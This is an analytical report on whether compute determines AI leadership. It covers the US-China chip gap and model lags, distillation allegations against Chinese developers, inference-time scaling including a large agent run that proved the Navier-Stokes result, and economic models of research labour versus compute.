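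According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That range makes China's total uncertain too. At the median, China would have had about 2 million, roughly a third of them smuggled, which is only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which a count of chips inside China misses.

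Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is far smaller than the largest American sites. It holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the compute gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need fast memory to supply their processors with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would produce about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. China's share of the world's compute will probably fall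 unless imports or smuggling increase.

The capability lag has not clearly widened. Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3's lag of about five months is near the low end. A sevenfold difference in national compute would give a lag of just over nine months by the formula, but national totals are a crude guide because several developers share each country's compute.

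Other evidence suggests that the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. The result was similar for Chinese open-weight models alone. But the analysis doesn't cover Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, which have done unusually well. Ho reported in April that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and quoted Z.AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the capability gap may be widening. A larger compute gap would take time to affect models, since the data centres now under construction haven't yet trained any.

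Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in 2026, although American private investment in AI was 23 times as large as China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A percentage difference in scores can't be converted into a lag in months, and it can shrink simply because both models are near a test's maximum score. Private investment also isn't a good measure of compute.

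### Copying an idea

A follower can reimplement a method once it knows the method works. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. Several other developers followed within months. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once somebody has done it, others know they can succeed and put in the effort. He has also heard, second-hand, that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

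Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and needed little extra compute for reasoning. R1 was also slightly less capable, scoring 139.3 on the ECI, compared with 142.7 for the full version of o1, released in December 2024. At the earlier rate of ten ECI points for ten times the compute, that difference corresponds to about twice the compute. DeepSeek therefore needed perhaps a fifth of the compute for the same capability, rather than a tenth.

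Most of R1's compute went into its base model, DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training added less than a fifth. A developer that already has a good base model can adopt this kind of breakthrough with little extra compute.

An earlier case is RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of Google DeepMind presenting AlphaFold 2 in 2020, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. Ho estimates that the team used about half as much compute as Google DeepMind. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

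Reimplementation can narrow a compute gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both adopt a method that makes training three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute is still tenfold. Leaders copy too, by reading published research and studying open-weight models, and researchers move between companies in both directions. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months for a training run, while the leader continued to improve. MiniMax and Z.AI still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't get all their methods by copying.

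### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy what another model can do without knowing how it was built. In the original form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. A rival that pays to use the teacher normally sees only the text of its answers. The rival can still send the teacher many questions, collect the worked solutions, discard the bad ones and train its own model to predict the remaining text.

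Training on a teacher model's solutions saves compute because the teacher has already found them. In reinforcement learning, a model often learns only whether its final answer was right, while a written solution gives it something to learn from at every step.

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or some 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of R1's training compute, though Alibaba's earlier pretraining of the Qwen model took far more compute than this step. The table gives the results Epoch AI lists for hard competition mathematics (AIME), easier competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

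| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1, but it used almost as many parameters for each token. The smallest still solved 84% of the easier mathematics problems, but it scored only 34% on the science questions, where guessing gives 25%.

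The estimated savings depend just as much on the test. Ho finds that distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, but hundreds of times or more on MATH. Broader evidence suggests a several-fold saving. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was one of several methods its developers used. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The difference is clearer on the ECI, where GPT-5 mini scores more than four points lower, equal to about four months of frontier progress.

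In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Their prompts focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

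Ho uses a figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, from the researcher Nathan Lambert. At that length, MiniMax would have collected around 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what R1 supplied to the Qwen models. Moonshot would have collected about 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. The token count may understate how much Claude helped DeepSeek, because Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

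Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. The amount of distillation Anthropic alleges doesn't match the companies' success very well. MiniMax allegedly did the most, but the best Chinese models of 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.AI, and Anthropic didn't accuse Z.AI.

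In July, Michael Kratsios, a US government technology official, made a similar accusation, that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Other researchers answered that there was no evidence for this and pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. That left time for some late training on Fable 5's answers, but K3's pretraining must have been finished or nearly finished when Fable 5 launched.

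### Is copying enough to close the gap?

Ho concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. He doubts that they invent better methods faster than developers with more compute, or that reimplementation helps them much more than their rivals. Distillation favours them, and he weakly guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. He acknowledges that he could be wrong if there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

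By the lag formula, cutting a tenfold gap to between twofold and threefold would leave a follower 3.3 to 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3, which came out three months after Ho's essay, fits this range on the ECI. No follower has taken the overall lead, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer. It was two months behind on Raschka's index, and Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it placed above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. scaling01 cautions that 58% of the Intelligence Index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

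Moonshot has also moved faster than scaling01 predicted in July. The forecast was that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI in March 2027, or in late December 2026 at the earliest. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview. Its lag could still be longer on the ECI, as Kimi K3's was.

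Kimi K3 matched the level the frontier had reached in late April. About 100 days later, K3.1 Pro matched the level from the start of September, so Moonshot covered some 130 days of frontier progress in that time. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which suggests that Moonshot made this progress without pretraining a new model.

None of this shows how much of Moonshot's progress came from copying. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and Moonshot may have used a lot more compute than earlier Chinese developers. Moonshot has released K3's weights, so other followers can now learn directly from the model.

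### Where followers do worse

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles that aren't public, and 44% to 78% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages.

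The longer lags on private benchmarks fit the same pattern. *How far behind are open models* suggests that developers of open-weight models are training towards the public tests, or failing to remove test questions from their training data. It also suggests that the gap in real work is larger still. Part of the extra lag on private benchmarks may come from faulty hosting, which can lower a model's scores. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret.

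Distillation could also produce uneven models. A student model learns mainly from the questions its developer asks the stronger model, and Anthropic says the three Chinese companies asked mostly about coding, tools and reasoning. But the benchmark results can't show whether unevenness comes from distillation or from ordinary training for tests.

Kimi K3's strength in coding didn't fully carry over to hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by British and American government institutes, in which models tried to exploit flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. The most capable models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On narrower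 hacking tasks, UK AISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best models from only four months earlier, so the lag can vary a good deal even within cybersecurity.

### Models that followers can't reach

A follower that catches up with the leader has nothing left to copy, so it has to find the next improvement itself, which takes more resources than copying. It may still be in a good position to do so, and Ho notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. But distilled solutions alone are generally not enough for a model to reason well in many kinds of task. For that, it generally needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, and therefore compute.

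A leader can slow distillation by keeping its best model from the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and selected customers got it on 7 April. The public first got a model of similar ability on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Until then, rivals without privileged access had no model at that level to learn from. The leader loses sales while it withholds a model, which limits how long it will want to do so.

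Lags counted from public releases leave out the time before release when a developer's staff can already use a model. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's level 175 days after that model's public launch. If Mythos Preview had already reached that level when Anthropic's staff got it, Ergo's lag was 280 days. Followers also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American developers spend longer on safety testing, which would make the published lags too short by perhaps another month.

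Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored about seven points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's own capabilities index. At the pace of Anthropic's releases since June, that lead is three to four months of progress. Kimi's 93-day lag doesn't include that lead.

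## How far does computation at the time of use loosen the link?

Extra computation while a model answers can make up for roughly a tenfold difference in training compute, but mainly on tasks the weaker model already sometimes completes. Training compute alone therefore predicts capability less well than it did before reasoning models. Total compute may predict it better, though the improvement may be small on ordinary benchmarks, where every leading developer can afford to run its models at full effort.

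### Ways to spend more compute on an answer

Inference means running a finished model, and inference-time scaling means using more compute at that stage to get better answers. The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. The model uses its earlier steps as it continues, which lets it split a problem into parts, find mistakes and try another approach.

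A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and use a checker to pick the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it takes about 2,300 attempts. In practice, attempts by one model often fail in the same way, so the true numbers are higher.

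The checker still has to recognise the correct answer. Software tests and proof checkers do this reliably, but for most written work the checker is another model, which also makes errors. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared more attempts with more training in a simplified mathematical model. Extra attempts were the better use of compute when the checker was good and the task easy enough, but their advantage shrank as the task got harder.

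Teams of agents divide a task, work at the same time and exchange results. Unlike independent attempts, this lets one agent build on another's partial solution. However, the agents use compute to read each other's messages as well as to do the work.

### What reasoning training adds

The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason counts as training compute, whereas inference-time scaling does not change the finished model's parameters. OpenAI measured the two effects separately for o1 and found that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's charts.

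Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its high-effort setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on the science test GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI argues that o1's reasoning training used little compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores. At the rate Denain found, 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the 29-point science gain alone would have taken about 260 times the compute.

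That comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and the scores combine the effects of reasoning training and longer answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero has a known base model. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took far less compute than pretraining. This result supports the claim that reasoning training is unusually productive, though R1-Zero also wrote longer answers as it learned.

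Gains this large may be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around when reasoning models arrived, but most of its evidence comes from programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning.

### One model, many scores

Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. The table gives 2026 results for two of these models. The Intelligence Index figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the programming scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and the puzzle scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

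| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Intelligence Index | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| Output tokens for that index, in millions | 10.3 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 32.3 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Vibe Code Bench (programming) | 76.7% | 82% | 89.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, standard setup | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
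| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, with its reasoning preserved | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scores just below the median of comparable models (44) at low effort and far above it at maximum effort. Most of the gain comes at the lower effort settings. Going from low to medium effort takes 1.8 times as many tokens and adds nine points, while going from extra high to maximum takes 1.7 times as many and adds two. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at high effort, and the settings above that cost more without improving its score.

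The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the effort setting is a poor measure of compute. In the standard setup, where only the model's saved notes carry over between steps, the run at low effort cost $38,166, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,098. A model that reasons less at each step presumably needs more steps. Preserving the model's reasoning between steps raised the score far more than any effort setting did, and more than halved the cost at most settings.

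Comparisons between developers' models now reflect both the quality of each model and how much compute the tester let it use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for that model on a coding benchmark at extra-high effort, compared with 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Some of that difference may come from the effort settings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, about five times as many as GPT-6 Astra, and each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54.

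But extra tokens don't explain every lead. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the previous version, Fable 5.1, on an earlier form of the index, the model's score rose from 58 to 66 as its output grew elevenfold. For almost every rival result near the top, Fable 5.1 had a setting that scored at least as high with no more tokens.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured how many tokens models with different training compute need to reach the same score. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. If these totals cover one pass through the test's 198 questions, the larger models generated about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100.

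A smaller model takes less compute to generate each token, so the difference in compute is narrower than the difference in tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 91 billion parameters, and one trained with 10^25 FLOP would have about 289 billion. The smaller model would then use 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP to answer a question and the larger one 3.2 × 10^14, a ratio of about 4.5.

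The smaller model also saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training. At these rates, it would have to answer about 8 billion questions before its longer answers used up that saving. A developer with a billion users could reach that number with eight questions from each, while a developer working on a few thousand hard research problems never would. These figures are rough because Ruiloba Portilla averaged the best results in each band of training compute, and the models in those bands also differ in their methods.

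*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) gives a general formula for this break-even point. Suppose one model has M times as many parameters as another and both train on the same text. Training takes three times as many FLOP per parameter and token as inference, so the pair use equal total compute when the smaller model multiplies its inference by

M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

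Here D_pretrain is the number of training tokens and D_inference is the number of tokens the larger model would generate over its period of use. With the same total compute, a model one-fourteenth the size can use 404 times as much inference if D_inference is a tenth of D_pretrain, but only 18 times as much if D_inference is ten times D_pretrain. In the paper's experiments with a larger model about 14 times the size, the smaller model with extra inference generally did better when expected use was light, but the larger model did better on the hardest questions.

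Other estimates of the exchange rate are similar. Ruiloba Portilla's overall figure is about 25 times the inference compute for each tenfold saving in training, somewhat worse than the rate inferred from GPQA. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson proposed a range of ten to a hundred times for the same saving. They expected each technique to save only about a factor of ten, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes, so a developer can't keep making this trade indefinitely.

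Two open-weight models that OpenAI released together show where computation at the time of use fails to substitute for training compute. Training gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute as training gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher at every token budget Ruiloba Portilla examined. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, each additional token raised the larger model's score five times as much as the smaller one's, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests conversations with customers. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks.

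The formula for repeated attempts suggests one reason. A small drop in training compute may lower a model's success rate on an easy question from 60% to 40%, and a few more attempts can make up for that. On a hard question, the same drop may lower the rate from 1% to almost zero, and even thousands of attempts may not help. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, although newer models could use more tokens before that happened.

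### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, asked whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A single agent writing 45 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra's speed at maximum effort, would need more than 90 years to write that much.

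The run combined all the methods above. Some groups of agents tried to prove that solutions stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in around 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. It later used its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

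What a model can achieve clearly depends on how much compute its developer gives it after training. The run doesn't show how much of the success came from the number of agents, because OpenAI reported no comparison with fewer agents on the same problem. OpenAI also used an internal model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. Training data may have contributed too. Two mathematicians had been working on closely related results, and OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

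The compute used was small compared with a training run. Even if the model had a trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of a training run of 10^26. This excludes the compute the agents used for reading, which may have been larger. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison reached a consistent estimate using GPT-6 Astra's public rates, pricing the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried at $15 million. The Navier–Stokes part would come to $6.5 million.

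### Does total compute predict better?

A dataset that records only training compute has one value for GPT-6 Astra and at least five scores to match it with. It also doesn't distinguish a model from one half its size trained on twice as much text, because both take the same training compute. With a fixed amount of inference compute, however, the smaller model can make twice as many attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best choice of model size and training text changes when the compute for those attempts is also counted. Developers have been moving toward smaller models trained on more text. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 40% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends.

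Training compute still predicts a good deal about capability when models get equal inference compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The relationship is loosest when evaluators compare models at whatever settings their developers chose.

Total compute covers both training and inference, so it should capture some of what training compute misses. In a simple example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, doubling inference compute lets a developer run twice as many copies of a model and get twice the output. METR's example of a thousand one-hour problems showed that more output isn't the same as more capability. Extra output becomes capability when a checker can pick out the best attempt or when agents can build on each other's work, as they did on Navier–Stokes.

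Suppose a leader has four times a follower's compute for both training and answering. By the Chinchilla rule, its model would be twice as large, so each token would take twice as much compute and the leader could write twice as many tokens per question. At the GPQA exchange rate, that is equivalent to another 1.8-fold advantage in training compute. The lag formula gives a lag of 9.6 months instead of 6.7, if the compute used per question doesn't grow over time. This is an original estimate, and it applies only to tasks on which neither model's score has levelled off.

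On most benchmarks, the size of a developer's chip fleet has little effect on how much compute its model can use. GPT-6 Astra generated 54 million tokens on the whole Intelligence Index at maximum effort, about 1/2,400 of what the Navier–Stokes agents generated. Even the Navier–Stokes run, at $6.5 million, would have cost less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Any of the five largest developers could have paid for it, so rivals were probably limited by their models rather than by a shortage of chips. A larger fleet would matter more for a problem that took a thousand times as much compute, or for a developer that wanted to do hundreds of runs of that size at once while still serving its users.

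## Can a developer find better algorithms without more compute?

A developer can find better algorithms without more compute by hiring better researchers or giving them better AI tools. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra research labour helps less and less unless compute grows with it. Existing estimates don't settle how quickly the gains shrink. Anthropic's models, for example, have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, but analysts disagree about how much of that speedup came from AI doing research and how much from running more experiments.

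### Labour and experiments

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to try them, and research compute runs the experiments that show which ideas work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, combines the two inputs in a formula:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone multiplies the speed by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.37, and doubling both doubles it. Labour here means how fast the whole staff works, including any help from AI. Doubling the number of employees helps less than doubling everyone's speed, because a bigger team has more work to coordinate.

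Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour too, with compute taking the rest. The choice matters most to a developer with little compute. Under his main estimate, a developer with a tenth of a rival's research compute needs researchers who work 6.6 times as fast as the rival's to make equal progress. The multiple falls to 2.7 with a labour exponent of 0.7 and rises to about 215 with 0.3. These multiples, like the other worked examples below, are this report's own calculations.

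The formula also implies that a developer with less research compute can fall further behind each year. Suppose the leader's methods become three times as efficient each year. A follower with equally good researchers but a quarter of the research compute would make its own methods only 1.8 times as efficient. If it never copied anything, it would fall another two and a half months behind every year, assuming the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold annually. Chinese developers' lag hasn't clearly widened since 2023, so copying probably makes up much of this difference.

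### When compute runs short

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if a shortage of one limits what the other can do. Researchers can save some compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run, or by running them at a small scale. But if an idea's benefit only shows up in a large run, they still need that run to confirm it.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the mix of inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Greenblatt's formula has a σ of exactly 1. The table shows how much faster algorithms would improve if labour grew while research compute stayed fixed, using the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

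| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 1.5× | 3.5× | 12.6× |
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 1.5× | 5.1× | 41× |

The value of σ makes little difference when labour doubles, unless labour and compute are nearly perfect complements. It makes a very large difference when labour increases a hundredfold, which no company could achieve by hiring but might achieve with AI. Greenblatt trusts his own formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

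Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted heavily towards compute. That shift gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

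The second estimate accounts for the growth of frontier models. If useful experiments have to grow with them, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments rather than FLOP. Each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. On this view, the companies spent a rising share of their money on experiments because they couldn't replace them with researchers. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

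Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The data on compute are better than the data on experiments, but if the simpler version were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer. The 27 yearly observations from four companies are little evidence for either version, and rapid growth in training compute explains most of the variation. Both versions may also be partly right, if small experiments can answer some questions but others need large ones.

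### What developers spend on research

Most research compute never goes into a finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Developer | Spending period | Research compute spending | Part for final runs | Spending on everything else |
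|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.AI | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

OpenAI's total comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, while MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from each model's estimated FLOP. They assumed that chips ran at roughly 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining and more slowly in reinforcement learning, and that an hour on one chip cost $1.50–$3.00. Companies spend research money months before a release, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later.

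MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. All three figures are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Z.AI's total leaves out hardware that the company owns.

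OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either MiniMax or Z.AI on final training runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The periods don't match exactly, but the difference suggests that comparing final runs understates how much more research a leading developer can do. Followers should be able to skip some experiments because leaders have already shown which ideas work, so final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's if one counts the Hailuo models, but Z.AI's is close to OpenAI's.

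The figures also show how rough the data behind the estimates of σ are. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it always equals a third of training compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside final runs as on them. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the years would, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

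### Can talent replace compute?

Better researchers speed up progress without any new chips, but the companies with the most compute can usually pay them the most. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho suspects that pay is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

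Greenblatt's formula gives a reason to expect this. If two companies have staffs of equal size but one has ten times the research compute, an extra researcher adds 2.8 times as much progress at that company. It can therefore afford to outbid the other for researchers. Good researchers also have a reason to prefer it at equal pay, because they can test more of their ideas.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer with much less compute, and others have moved from universities to the largest companies. Ho doubts that, on balance, such moves favour developers with less compute. But these moves make a lead in methods harder to keep than a lead in chips.

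A shortage of compute might make researchers more inventive. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that reduces the memory a model needs for earlier text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A company with small training runs can also risk trying an unusual design. A company with enormous runs would lose far more if the design failed, so it may prefer a proven one.

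Ho answers that the biggest advances of the past decade, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. He concedes that inventing them may not have required much compute. Google and OpenAI also employed many of the best researchers, so one can't separate the effects of compute and talent in their record. A shortage of compute probably affects which ideas researchers look for more than how many they find. DeepSeek's two inventions both save resources, as one would expect from a company short of them.

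Meta's hiring drive for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is the closest thing to a test of whether hiring helps. Ho wrote in April 2026 that it wasn't yet clear what the drive had achieved. By September, Meta had recovered to third place among developers.

Meta's compute grew rapidly during 2025, but the combined compute of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks grew about as fast, so Meta's share hardly changed. Extra chips therefore explain less of Meta's recovery than they might seem to. Hiring and better use of the chips Meta already had are both plausible explanations, but hiring hadn't put Meta in the lead by November.

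### Anthropic's acceleration

AI can increase research labour much more than hiring can. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI had increased research labour there. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

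The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 estimate partly reflects Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before recent internal models were added to the data.

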